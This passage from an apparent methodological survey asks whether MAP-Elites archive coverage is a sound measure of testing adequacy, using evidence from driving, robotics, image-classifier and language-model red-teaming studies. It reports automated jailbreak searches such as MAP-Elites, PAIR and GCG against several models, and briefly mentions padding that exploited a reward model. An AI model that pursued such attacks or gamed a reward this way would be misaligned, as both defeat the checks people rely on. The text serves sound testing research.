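Coverage can also stay nearly the same while a search finds fewer failures. Munshi and colleagues reran MAP-Elites with a severity score that measured only toxicity, which misses harmful content written in a neutral or technical tone. On Llama-3-8B, coverage fell only from 63.04% to 62.08%, but the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288. On GPT-OSS-20B, coverage fell by less than one percentage point, while failing cells fell from 146 to 103. The search apparently reached mostly the same cells but kept milder tests in them.

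### A correlation built into the count

Failing cells are a subset of filled cells, so some correlation between the two counts is almost guaranteed. An archive with 45 filled cells can have at most 45 failing ones, while one with 394 can have many more.

A simple model shows how large it can be. Suppose that several archives of the same system fill $\mu$ cells on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Suppose also that each filled cell fails with probability $q$, independently of the others and of how many cells the search fills. The correlation between filled and failing cells is then

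$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{(1-q)\,\mu}{q\,\sigma^2}}}$$

With $\mu = 300$, $\sigma = 50$ and $q = 0.5$, this gives $r = 0.94$. If only a tenth of the filled cells fail, $r$ is still 0.69. The calculation does not depend on what the features mean or on whether the failures come from one fault or a hundred.

The overlap between filled and failing cells weakens what would otherwise be the most favourable result in the paper. Munshi and colleagues also tested five other models, with three runs of 3,000 queries per model. Coverage and failing cells ranked these models identically, from Mistral Large 3 (27.9% and 146 failing cells) down to Haiku 3.5 (18.6% and 71). The Mistral Large 3 runs also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 80 for filled cells and 77 for failing cells. The two counts must have risen and fallen together, because about 84% of the filled cells in these runs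 were failing, so a run that filled more cells could hardly avoid finding more failing ones.

Looking at the share of filled cells that fail reduces the problem. On GPT-OSS-20B, this share was 64% for MAP-Elites and 18% for PAIR. Its rank correlation with coverage is −0.2 across five methods on GPT-OSS-20B and, with GCG left out, exactly 0 across four methods on Llama-3-8B. These are too few methods to show that coverage is useless, but the apparent agreement on Llama-3-8B largely disappears.

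The same difficulty affects *Towards Reliable AI* (2023), a study of driving systems in which Neelofar and Aleti proposed several adequacy measures. They reduced each scenario's most predictive features to two coordinates and plotted the scenarios on a map. They then built 30 test suites from each of two existing collections. Every suite had 2,500 scenarios, so suite size cannot explain the results, and the share of failing scenarios ranged from 5% to 75%. The measure closest to visited-cell coverage was the percentage of the map's feasible area that a suite occupied. It correlated moderately with the number of failures, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

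Another of Neelofar and Aleti's measures, the area where failures outnumber passes, had a very strong and significant correlation. This is to be expected, because failures are the majority in few places when 5% of a suite's scenarios fail and nearly everywhere when 75% do. They describe the correlation as evidence that the measure is effective at detecting faults, but they counted failing scenarios as bugs and had set the number of failing scenarios themselves.

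### Repeated failures

Counting individual failures instead of cells avoids the subset problem but can be just as misleading. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that learn by trial and error, including one that steers a simulated car around a track. The simulator is slow, so they trained a model to predict which tracks would make the car leave the road. Each search algorithm used the model's predictions to propose 50 tracks, which the researchers then ran in the simulator.

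One of these algorithms started from failures in the agent's training log and altered them. On average, 36.8 of its 50 tracks caused a failure, but 33.0 of those were exact replays of failures already in the log, so the raw count greatly overstated how productive the algorithm was. It found only 3.8 new failures, compared with 12.2 for a simpler method that ranked a fresh pool of tracks by predicted risk.

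Xu and colleagues grouped the new failures by how the car drifted from the centre of the road. The altered tracks covered 1.1 groups per run and the ranked ones covered 4.8. They repeated the grouping with every number of groups from 2 to 40, since a single choice could favour one method. When they used the ranking method for the car, several rival prediction models covered more groups than theirs in coarse groupings, but theirs covered the most in finer ones.

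MAP-Elites keeps one test per cell, so identical copies cannot fill an archive, but different tests that exploit the same weakness can fill many cells. This apparently happened with padding in the reward model that Shihab and Afrin attacked. Xu and colleagues treat even their groups as only a proxy for distinct faults.

### Measuring against failures found independently

A more reliable check is to find out where a system fails before judging any search. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) did this for an industrial system that parks a car automatically. In the scenario, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, and only three things vary: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. The researchers tried 25 values of each, ran all 15,625 combinations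 in about 43 hours, and found 558 failures.

They then measured how well a search had covered these known failures. If $Z$ is the set of known failures and $A$ is the set that the search found, their measure is the average distance from each known failure to the nearest one found:

$$\text{CID}(A,Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\; \min_{x \in A} \|z - x\|$$

Lower values of the measure are better. In one illustration, failures occupy two separate regions. A few tests in each region give a value of 0.163, while many tests in one region and none in the other give 0.237. A search therefore scores worse if it keeps finding the same kind of failure, however many failures it finds.

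Sorokin and colleagues studied searches that use Pareto optimisation, which scores each test on several objectives at once, such as how close the car comes to the pedestrian and how fast it is then moving. The search keeps a test if no other test is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They argue that such a search is bound to cover failures poorly because, with two objectives, the best tests lie along a curve, whereas the failures fill an area.

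The experiments supported the argument. With 2,000 test runs each, random testing had an average CID of 0.073, compared with 0.231 for NSGA-II, a widely used Pareto method. In one pair of runs, NSGA-II found 429 failures bunched together, while random testing found only 89, spread over the failure region. Rewarding NSGA-II for finding varied tests improved its score to 0.153, still about twice that of random testing. Random testing also did better on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. With a stricter definition of failure, which left only 62 known failures in the parking system, the difference between random testing and NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant.

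These results depend on the goal of the search. NSGA-II was better at finding individual failures quickly. In *TESTNAV* (2026), Pareto search scored 0.704 and random search 0.510 on how quickly they recovered the best trade-offs between two objectives. The parking scenario also suits random testing because it has only three variables, so 2,000 random tests can spread through the whole space, much like the grid that produced the known failures.

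Sorokin and colleagues did not test MAP-Elites, because it is not a Pareto method. It may well do better, since it makes tests compete only within their own cells. Their method could settle the question for small systems. They point out that DeepHyperion's measures of spread cannot, because nobody knew where all the failures were. They also warn that their measure is meant for evaluating search algorithms and is not an adequacy criterion. It requires mapping every failure in advance, and a tester who could do that would not need the search.

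### Planted faults

Distance still does not show whether two failures have different causes. Researchers can tell if they plant the faults themselves, because they know what each fault is. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, came close to the experiment needed for archive coverage. Their grid divided three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its target, into six levels each, for 216 cells. The program generated random road maps and ran a map only if its cell was empty. Like Byun and colleagues' selection, this kept the first test in each cell instead of the worst.

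They planted seven faults, such as halving the range at which the car could see road markings, and ran each map once with each fault. The coverage-guided method filled about 80% of the cells. With the same computing time, random testing ran more maps but filled only 36%. Both methods found all seven faults.

Some results slightly favoured coverage. The coverage-guided method revealed an average of 5.05 faults per map, compared with 4.50 for random testing. The largest differences were for the two faults that affected overtaking, probably because filling the grid required some long journeys, on which the car was more likely to overtake. In a further experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied coverage between 38% and 68% and compared it with the percentage of runs that revealed a fault. Coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in that percentage ($r^2 = 0.168$).

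This is weak evidence either way, because the faults were too easy to trigger. The researchers created 20 faults but chose seven easy ones, because the car was so unreliable that about a third of runs included an accident even with no planted fault. When random testing finds every fault, a better method cannot find more. The percentage of runs also doesn't measure the number of distinct faults found, so a varied suite could find more faults in total even if each of its tests revealed fewer.

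Later work used a more realistic driving simulator but only three faults. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car at a T-junction in varied weather. Their generator favoured the levels of each feature it had used least. It triggered about as many planted faults as random testing.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were also too easy to detect, so they made them subtler. For example, the car normally reacted to another vehicle once its detector was 70% confident that one was there. Tahir and Alexander had raised this threshold to 95%, but Proma and Alexander raised it only to 80%. They expected the coverage-guided method to do better with this change, but random testing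 again revealed more failures. Three faults are too few to settle the matter, and how often a fault causes a failure doesn't show how many faults a suite can detect.

### What a fair test would look like

None of these planted-fault studies used quality-diversity archives, and Munshi and colleagues, who did, planted no faults. A fair test would combine the two approaches:

1. Take one reasonably reliable system and make about 20 copies, each with a different planted fault. People who do not know the grid's features should choose the faults, or they may choose ones that the grid happens to suit.
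2. Run MAP-Elites many times on the original system, with the same fixed grid and the same number of test runs each time. Changing the random seed and the size of the alterations should make some archives fuller than others.
3. Run the tests in each archive on every faulty copy. A fault counts as detected if a test that passes on the original system fails on the copy.
4. Correlate coverage with the number of distinct faults detected.

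Even this correlation would be partly built in, because a fuller archive contributes more tests to step 3. The remedy is to log every test each search runs and compare the archive with a random set of the same size drawn from that log. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues made a similar comparison for ordinary programs. If the archive detects more faults than the random set, sorting tests into cells has helped. If the two detect equally many, fuller archives find more faults only because they contain more tests. Random testing with the same budget would show whether the search itself was worth running.

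The faults also need to vary in difficulty, or the test would repeat the main weakness of Hawkins and Alexander's experiment. Researchers could use a trial run to remove faults that every archive detects or that none does.

Five archives would be far too few. Researchers would need about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, or about 30 for a correlation of 0.5. Zohdinasab and colleagues allowed ten hours per run for driving. At that rate, 85 archives would take 850 hours of simulation, plus the time to run the archives' tests on the faulty copies.

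## Whether coverage is still evidence when the search is built to raise it

Until somebody runs such an experiment, a tester has to judge whether a search that filled 80% of its cells tested well. Coverage is evidence of good testing only if poor testing would probably have filled fewer cells. A search that is rewarded for filling cells may not meet this condition, because the reward may raise coverage even when the testing is poor.

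### The argument in numbers

Suppose that half of all testing campaigns are good, meaning that they would expose most of a system's serious faults, and half are poor. At first nobody tries to raise coverage. Good campaigns reach 80% coverage 95% of the time, and poor ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a campaign with 80% coverage was good is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = 0.76$$

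Now suppose every campaign uses a search that fills cells, and poor campaigns reach 80% coverage 90% of the time. The probability that a campaign with 80% coverage is good falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51, barely above the 0.50 the tester started with. Reaching 80% now provides almost no evidence of good testing, because poor campaigns reach it nearly as often as good ones.

The tester could require higher coverage. Suppose good and poor campaigns are equally common, and 60% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones reach 95% coverage even with the search. A campaign that reaches 95% would then have a 0.75 probability of being good. So optimisation may only raise the threshold at which coverage is useful evidence. But finding that threshold requires knowing how often good and poor campaigns reach each level, which only experiments with known faults could show.

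### Goodhart's law

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which it can happen, and all four could affect archives:

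- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for luck. A team that runs twenty searches and reports the fullest archive has partly picked the luckiest search.
- *Extremal*: the measure and the goal separate at extreme values. Coverage might track good testing up to 60%, say, if only contrived roads can fill the remaining cells.
- *Causal*: an action changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. A measuring error that puts a test in an empty cell has this effect.
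- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims exploits the measure. A supplier whose contract requires 80% coverage has a reason to choose whichever generator fills cells most cheaply.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind of Goodhart's law as apparently the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for luck. If luck accounts for half the variance in coverage between searches, and coverage is normally distributed, a search that scored 10 points above average should score about 5 points above it when repeated. The causal kind is harder to correct, because the tester has to find out how many of the filled cells stand for behavior that the search didn't test.

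A measure can stop being informative without the goal suffering. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the gap between the two. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $a$ and $b$ and $a > b$, then among cases that score above a high threshold $m$,

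$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a}{a+b}\,m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Corr}(G, M \mid M > m) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{a(a+b)}{b}}$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the goal averages about $0.8m$, so it rises with the threshold, while the correlation is about $4.5/m$ and shrinks towards zero. Pushing the measure up therefore improves the goal, but among the top scorers a higher score hardly helps to identify the better ones. In another of their examples, the gap can take enormous values and tends to be largest when the goal is low. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal to its minimum. These results show what can happen to archives but don't predict what will, because they concern quantities that can grow without limit, whereas coverage stops at 100%.

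### If exploration is the purpose

Supporters of quality-diversity search can reply that filling cells is a legitimate goal. People use the search to explore, so a full archive is a sign that it worked.

Suppose they are right that the search improves testing, so that 80% of campaigns are now good instead of half. With the same rates of 95% and 90%, a campaign that reaches 80% coverage has a 0.81 probability of being good. That probability was already 0.80 before anyone measured coverage, so the tester can be fairly confident, but almost entirely because this kind of search usually produces good testing. The reply can therefore justify using the search, but it doesn't make coverage a good way to check whether a particular campaign was good.

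Coverage also has a more modest meaning, as a record of which combinations the search tried, and this meaning holds even when the search is optimised for coverage. If a search ran a valid test in 20 of 25 cells, it tried those 20 combinations, whatever it was designed to maximise. The reply is strongest here, but it assumes that every counted test is valid and belongs in its cell. A search can fill cells with tests that fail one or both requirements.

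### Tests that reach a cell by luck

Many simulators are partly random. Other cars may move differently on each run, for example, so the same road might have dense traffic in one run out of fifty. MAP-Elites normally runs each test once. If that run happens to have dense traffic, the algorithm puts the road in the "dense traffic" cell, and the cell counts as visited from then on.

The search can also favour unstable tests. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes a known bias of MAP-Elites towards solutions whose descriptors vary a lot. These solutions survive because they easily spread into several cells. Suppose a test is equally likely to land in any of ten empty cells. Twenty near-copies of it would fill an average of $10(1 - 0.9^{20}) = 8.8$ cells, although the tester had tried essentially one scenario.

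Robotics researchers have measured how serious the problem can be in archives of robot controllers rather than tests. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added random noise to the score and the descriptor in three tasks, including the control of a six-legged robot. Their grids had about 10,000 cells. When they ran each elite 50 times and averaged the results, fewer than 20% of the elites belonged in the cells where MAP-Elites had put them.

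Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, used milder and more realistic noise on two simulated walking robots by slightly varying the starting position and speed of their joints. They call the archive that a search returns *illusory*, and build a *corrected* archive by running each elite many times and filing it by its average behaviour. For each elite in the corrected archive, they estimated the probability that a single run would land in its cell. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of elites that land in their own cells when each is run once. On grids of 1,024 cells, the totals for MAP-Elites were 13.4 for a four-legged robot and 19.8 for a two-legged one. The searches took up to 430 million and 230 million runs respectively, so a small budget does not explain the result.

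Noise inflates scores as well. In Flageat and Cully's 2023 comparison, MAP-Elites overestimated the total score of its archive more than any other method. A version that generated every solution at random overestimated less on three of the four tasks. On the two-legged robot task, the random version also had the better archive after re-running. MAP-Elites keeps trying similar solutions until one gets a lucky score, which has fewer chances to happen when every solution is random.

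These figures do not carry over directly to tests. A grid of 25 large cells would misplace far fewer tests than one with 10,000 small cells, and some simulators have little noise. Luck also matters less for failures than for descriptors, because a car that leaves its lane in one run out of twenty has a real problem. For example, Munshi and colleagues attacked language models under a setting that makes their answers vary. If a kind of request draws a harmful answer 5% of the time, a search that tries 40 such requests in one cell has an 87% chance of recording at least one failure. The failure is genuine, but the elite's severity describes an answer that a user should not normally expect.

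### Invalid tests and changed labels

A cell can also hold an invalid test, which should not count toward coverage. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels used in the task. They ran five test generators against image classifiers, starting from images of a single class in each dataset, such as the digit 5. Two automatic checkers and 220 people then judged whether the images that the classifiers had apparently misclassified were valid. The checkers accepted 84% of these images as valid and agreed with people 78% of the time.

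The averages hide large differences between generators, such as the two in the table. DeepJanus moves the control points of a digit's curves, much as DeepHyperion does. Sinvad changes an image's compressed code and rebuilds the image from the changed code. The last column gives the share of valid images that people still gave the original label.

| Generator and images | Valid, automatic checkers | Valid, people | Label unchanged |
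|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, handwritten digits | 97–100% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0–1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, handwritten digits | 97–100% | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, photographs | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The checkers rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, most of which people could read, and accepted Sinvad's photographs, two-fifths of which people judged invalid. The checkers measure how well a network trained on ordinary images can reconstruct a new image, and a meaningless patchwork of familiar textures is easy to reconstruct.

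A generator can also change an image's correct label. If it reshapes a 5 until people read it as a 1, and the classifier answers "1", the software records a failure although the classifier is right. For house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their labels on average across the five generators, so most of the apparent failures among these images were unreliable.

None of the five generators fills an archive, but these errors would affect an archive in predictable ways. Invalid tests would inflate visited-cell coverage, and changed labels would inflate failing-cell coverage. A false failure can also appear very severe, since a classifier may be certain that a reshaped 5 is a 1. MAP-Elites would then keep it over a milder but genuine failure. Removing bad elites at the end would not bring back the good tests they displaced, so tests have to be checked before they enter the archive.

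### Cells that a language model assigns

A formula can calculate the number of turns in a road, but the indirectness of a request to a language model has to be judged, often by another language model. Munshi and colleagues used GPT-5-Mini to score each request from 0 to 1 for indirectness and for claimed authority. With 25 levels per feature, each level is 0.04 wide, so a small scoring error can move a request to another cell. They say people should validate the models that judged harm, but they report no accuracy check for the model that assigned cells.

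Two features of their search could make such errors worse. Half of its changes were meant to move a request along one of the grid's two axes, and GPT-5-Mini both scored and rewrote the requests. If it wrongly scores requests containing "hypothetically" as very indirect, it may add that word to make a request more indirect and then give the result a high score. A cell meant for very indirect requests would then contain one that is not very indirect.

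Even rare scoring errors accumulate over a long search. Suppose no request truly belongs in a cell, but the scoring model wrongly assigns one request in 5,000 to it. After 15,000 requests, the probability that the cell is filled is $1 - (1 - 1/5000)^{15000}$, or about 95%. A later request can replace the misassigned one, but ordinary MAP-Elites never empties a cell, so the cell continues to count toward coverage. An adequacy measure is supposed never to fall as tests are added, and coverage retains these errors because it meets that requirement.

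### When coverage stays low

Supporters also reply that low coverage is informative if the search was designed to raise it. In the example with equal numbers of good and poor campaigns, 5% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones fail to reach 80% coverage despite the search. A campaign below 80% therefore has a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10) = 0.33 of being good. Low coverage is still a useful warning, but it is weaker than it was before anyone optimised coverage, when the probability would have been 0.05/(0.05 + 0.70) = 0.07. It becomes a strong warning again only if good campaigns almost never miss the target. If the search enabled 99% of good campaigns to reach 80%, the probability would be 0.09, but still only a tenth of the poor campaigns would fall below 80% and be identified.

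Low coverage can also have several causes. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites filled only 36% of the cells, and Munshi and colleagues suggest that much of the grid was hard to reach through its alterations. PAIR, which was not designed to fill the grid, filled 63%, so it must have reached at least 168 cells that MAP-Elites left empty. Impossible cells therefore cannot explain all of the shortfall. Part of it came from a limitation of the search, which a tester needed a second method to recognise.

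### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to deal with noise is to remove it. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) suggests that diversity can serve as a measure of test coverage. Its experiments fixed all the randomness in the simulators, so each test produced the same behaviour every time. But a filled cell then records a scenario under only one sequence of chance events, and the same scenario may turn out differently under another.

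Otherwise the tester can re-run the elites. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) calls the archive returned by a search in a noisy setting "not trustworthy" and uses up to 512 runs per elite to correct it. At one minute per run, 512 runs for each of the 20 elites in the driving example would take about a week. A tester who only wants to know how far to trust the coverage figure can re-run each elite just once. If 300 of 500 elites land in their cells again, elites return to their cells about 60% of the time on average, give or take four percentage points. These 500 runs are enough to warn the tester about the coverage figure, but they don't show which elites are reliable.

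Re-running can also happen during the search. Flageat and colleagues spend a quarter of each round's runs on the archive's elites and refile them by their updated averages. Their method matched or beat the best alternative on every task they tried, though it leaves a quarter fewer runs for new solutions each round. Re-running every new candidate is much less efficient. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) concludes that a version of MAP-Elites with 30 runs per candidate would not fill the grid. Flageat and Cully also found in 2023 that this approach can hinder exploration, because it rejects unstable solutions that might have led to better ones.

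Grillotti and colleagues altered the solutions to make them more stable. This raised the expected number of elites in the right cell from 13.4 to 454 for the four-legged robot and from 19.8 to 562 for the two-legged one. The process took up to 430 million runs, starting from archives that had taken 2 million to build. It could also be the wrong approach for testing, because it might replace a rare, dangerous failure with a scenario that behaves predictably.

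Checking validity takes people's time. Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people to judge 1,080 images, with two people per image. People can feasibly judge the few hundred elites in a final archive, but usually not every candidate before it enters. A practical compromise is to filter candidates with an automatic checker and ask people to examine a sample of both the accepted and the rejected ones. The sample would show how often the checker accepts invalid candidates and how often it rejects valid ones.

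A tester can also measure coverage on descriptors that the search never used. Suppose the search fills a grid of traffic and curvature, while the simulator also logs the weather and the number of pedestrians. If the tests cover many combinations of weather and pedestrians too, the search has probably explored more than its own grid required. If they don't, the search may have filled its cells with minor variations on a few scenarios. In the neuron coverage experiment, raising coverage made the network answer "8" far more often. The researchers detected this kind of narrowing because they also measured the spread of answers.

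In the numerical example, suppose that 95% of good campaigns and 30% of poor ones pass a check on unused descriptors, and that passing it is independent of ordinary coverage once campaign quality is known. Passing both checks would raise the probability of good testing from 0.51 to 0.77. Logging extra features takes little effort, but the tester has to choose them before seeing the results. Features that closely follow those in the grid, such as steering angle and curvature, add almost no evidence. If the team later adjusts its search to raise the new figure, that figure becomes a target too.

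Coverage on descriptors that the search did not use is also not enough by itself to show that testing was adequate. PAIR's search was not guided by Munshi and colleagues' grid, and on GPT-OSS-20B it had higher coverage of that grid but found fewer failing cells.

Running a random search with the same budget doubles the amount of testing but shows how easy the grid is to fill. If random tests fill 78% of the cells, a search that reaches 80% has added little. On the small grid of edits to reasoning, random edits found at least as many failing cells as MAP-Elites did. If random tests fill only 5%, the search has added a lot of coverage, but it may have done so by exploring or by exploiting errors. The comparison should therefore use archives that the tester has already re-run and checked for validity. On the two-legged robot, that correction reversed the ranking of the two methods.

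## Whether the grid divides up what matters

Even if every test is valid and belongs in its cell, coverage is the fraction of cells filled, so it depends on which cells the tester chooses and how many. The table shows the coverage of the twenty tests from the driving archive on six grids. The last two rows assume that every test took place on a clear day, as all of DeepHyperion's driving tests did.

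| Grid | Cells | Filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Heavy and dense traffic merged | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Sharp and very sharp bends merged as well | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Every original level split in two | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Traffic replaced by five kinds of weather | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Weather added as a third feature | 125 | 20 | 16% |

The agent and the tests are the same in every row. The two grids with weather have the lowest scores, and if low sun blinds the agent, those scores come closest to showing how little the tester knows.

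Changing the resolution before the search also changes the search, because MAP-Elites makes new tests from stored ones and a finer grid can store more. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) compared three algorithms on an artificial problem, first with 100 × 100 cells and then with 500 × 500. On the finer grid, coverage rose for ordinary MAP-Elites and for CMA-ME, a version that adapts how it alters solutions. Coverage fell for a third version, which had beaten both on the coarser grid. CMA-ME now came first. On the simpler form of the problem, it filled 7.7% of the cells, the third version 5.8%, and ordinary MAP-Elites 2.9%. Two testing tools compared by coverage could also rank differently at another resolution.

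### Which cells count

DeepHyperion's map starts as a single cell and grows whenever a test has a feature value outside the range found so far. In an example from Zohdinasab and colleagues, the first test lands at position (2, 3) and a later one at (5, 1). The map then runs from 2 to 5 on one feature and from 1 to 3 on the other, which makes 12 cells. If coverage were expressed as a percentage, finding the later test would have lowered it from 100% to 17%, because only two of the 12 cells are filled.

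To compare tools, Zohdinasab and colleagues redrew the maps to run from the lowest to the highest value that any of the tools had reached. Values beyond that range do not count as gaps. Suppose a map divides the sharpness of bends into five levels. Sharpness can range from 0 to 10, but no tool gets past 5, so the five levels cover only 0 to 5, and a tool whose tests cover that range fills all of them. If a new tool in the comparison reaches 10, each level becomes twice as wide, and the first tool's tests fill only three of the five.

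Mouret and Clune divided by the number of cells filled by any run, which has a similar drawback. A single run evaluated alone would score 100%, and leaving out the strongest algorithm can raise the coverage of the others. This does little harm when the aim is to rank algorithms in one experiment. But to judge whether testing was sufficient, the tester needs ranges from outside the search, such as the sharpest bend on the roads where the car will operate.

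### What an empty cell means

A cell may be empty because no valid test belongs there. For example, a road with no turns cannot contain a very sharp bend. *Optimisation and Illumination of a Real-world Workforce Scheduling and Routing Application* (2018), which used MAP-Elites to plan staff visits, warns that some of its cells may have no feasible solution. Its coverage was often above 70%, which could mean that nearly all the fillable cells were filled or that many were not.

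The search may also have missed a cell that it could have filled. If the archive accepts only failures, or only tests above a minimum severity, as Munshi and colleagues' archive apparently did, an empty cell may instead be one that the search tested and where the system behaved safely. A tester can avoid this confusion by labelling cells. In slides on a later tool, Riccio, Tonella and Zohdinasab (2023) mark cells as misclassified, correctly classified or unknown.

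One valid test proves that a cell is possible, whether the test comes from a search, a recorded drive or a scenario built by hand. Proving that a cell is impossible takes an argument from geometry or the simulator's rules. A tester who has neither a valid test nor such an argument can aim a search at the empty cell. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) describes a tool that does this for a chosen combination of features. It generated up to 29 times as many failing inputs with those features as the comparison method. In *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a version for driving systems generated an average of up to 60 times as many. Both versions look for failures, so a tester who only wants to know whether a cell is possible should drop that goal and reward closeness to the cell.

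If neither an aimed search nor random testing reaches a cell, that does not prove the cell is impossible to reach. Random testing can, however, put an upper limit on how often a generator reaches it. If 1,000 independent random tests from one generator all miss a cell, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of that generator's tests land there. Another generator might still reach the cell easily.

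Coverage of the possible cells is therefore often known only as a range. In the driving example, it could be anywhere from 80% to 100% until somebody checks whether the five empty cells are possible. If geometry rules out three of them, the range narrows to between 91% and 100%, and the tester has two cells left to investigate.

### When one test can fill many cells

The rule for storing tests can matter as much as the grid. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026) evolved synthetic sounds with MAP-Elites. A classifier scored each sound for 521 categories, such as musical instruments, and each category was a cell. By default, a sound took every cell that was empty or held a sound with a lower score for that category. All the cells started empty, so the first sound filled all 521 and coverage was complete immediately. In a second set of runs,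 a sound could take only the cell for its highest-scoring category, and coverage reached 57.4%.

Testers of language models could face the same choice. If a tester made a cell for each of the ten kinds of harm that Munshi and colleagues rated, and let a request fill more than one cell, a single request could fill all ten. The archive would then lose one of its advantages over neuron coverage.

### Which archives have the formal properties

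Suppose the grid is fixed, each test belongs to one cell, and running a test again never changes its cell. If $c(t)$ is the cell of a valid test $t$ and $M$ is the number of cells, the coverage of a test set $T$ is

$$\text{cov}(T) = \frac{|\{c(t) : t \in T\}|}{M}$$

This measure has the three properties that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues consider essential. An extra test either fills a new cell or changes nothing, so coverage never falls. The order of the tests makes no difference, and coverage cannot exceed 1. It also shows diminishing returns, because new tests can fill only cells that are still empty. However, if some cells are impossible to fill, even exhaustive testing scores less than 1, which violates a requirement that Zhu and colleagues list.

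Other kinds of archive lose some of these properties:

| Archive | Never falls as tests are added | Order makes no difference | Known maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid, repeatable descriptors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growing map, percentage of cells | No | Yes | Yes, but one test can reach it |
| Growing map, number of cells | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grid with moving boundaries | No | Only if the tester keeps every test | Yes |
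| Distance-based archive, number of tests | No | No | Usually not |

A growing map also breaks the rule of diminishing returns, under which a test adds no more coverage to a larger set of tests than to a smaller one within it. In DeepHyperion's example, adding a test at (3, 2) straight after the first would reduce coverage from 100% to 50%, because the map would then have four cells with only two filled. Adding the same test after the one at (5, 1) would raise coverage from 2/12 to 3/12. Counting filled cells instead avoids this problem, but the count has no known maximum.

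Moving the boundaries between levels causes a similar problem. Six tests at sharpness 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fill all five levels if the levels divide the range from 0 to 5. Adding a test at 10 widens the levels, and the seven tests fill only four of them. The order of the tests can also matter, because MAP-Elites discards the milder of two tests that share a cell. If a boundary later moves between their positions, the discarded test cannot fill the second cell.

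Distance-based archives have no grid and store a test if it is far enough from every test already stored. With a minimum distance of 1, tests at 0 and 1.2 both enter. If a test at 0.6 arrives first, neither enters, so the larger set of tests produces the smaller archive.

Other methods sort tests into groups of similar ones, and the number of groups is just as unstable. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, grouped the same 3,139 requests in four ways. One measure of similarity compared the general meaning of two requests. The other asked a model whether each request implied the other. They combined each measure with two rules for forming groups:

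| Similarity measure | Groups around a leading request | Groups from chains of similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | 356 | 167 |
| Mutual implication | 463 | 10 |

One of the ten groups held 96% of the grouped requests and mixed many topics. The chain rule can join two unrelated requests through a series of intermediate ones, so adding a request can merge two groups and lower the count. In later searches with the same number of tests, the settings that produced more groups did not consistently produce more varied attacks. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of groups alone does not establish quality and diversity.

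### What different features reveal

A fixed grid can have every formal property and still divide up the wrong features. Mazouni and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the choice of features matters. They tested trained agents on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs over obstacles, and driving a taxi around a small map. They used MAP-Elites and also Novelty Search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores severity. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and the archives had 50 × 50 cells.

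For the walking robot, they tried four pairs of features. The main pair was the distance the robot covered and the angle of its body, and the others used properties such as the force at its joints. MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty Search ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites probably depended less on the choice of features because it also searches for severe tests.

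This is mildly reassuring for users of MAP-Elites. But earlier researchers had designed all these features to describe walking, so the experiment does not show what effect a poor choice of features would have. It also measured how features affect the number of failures, not whether a fuller grid means better testing.

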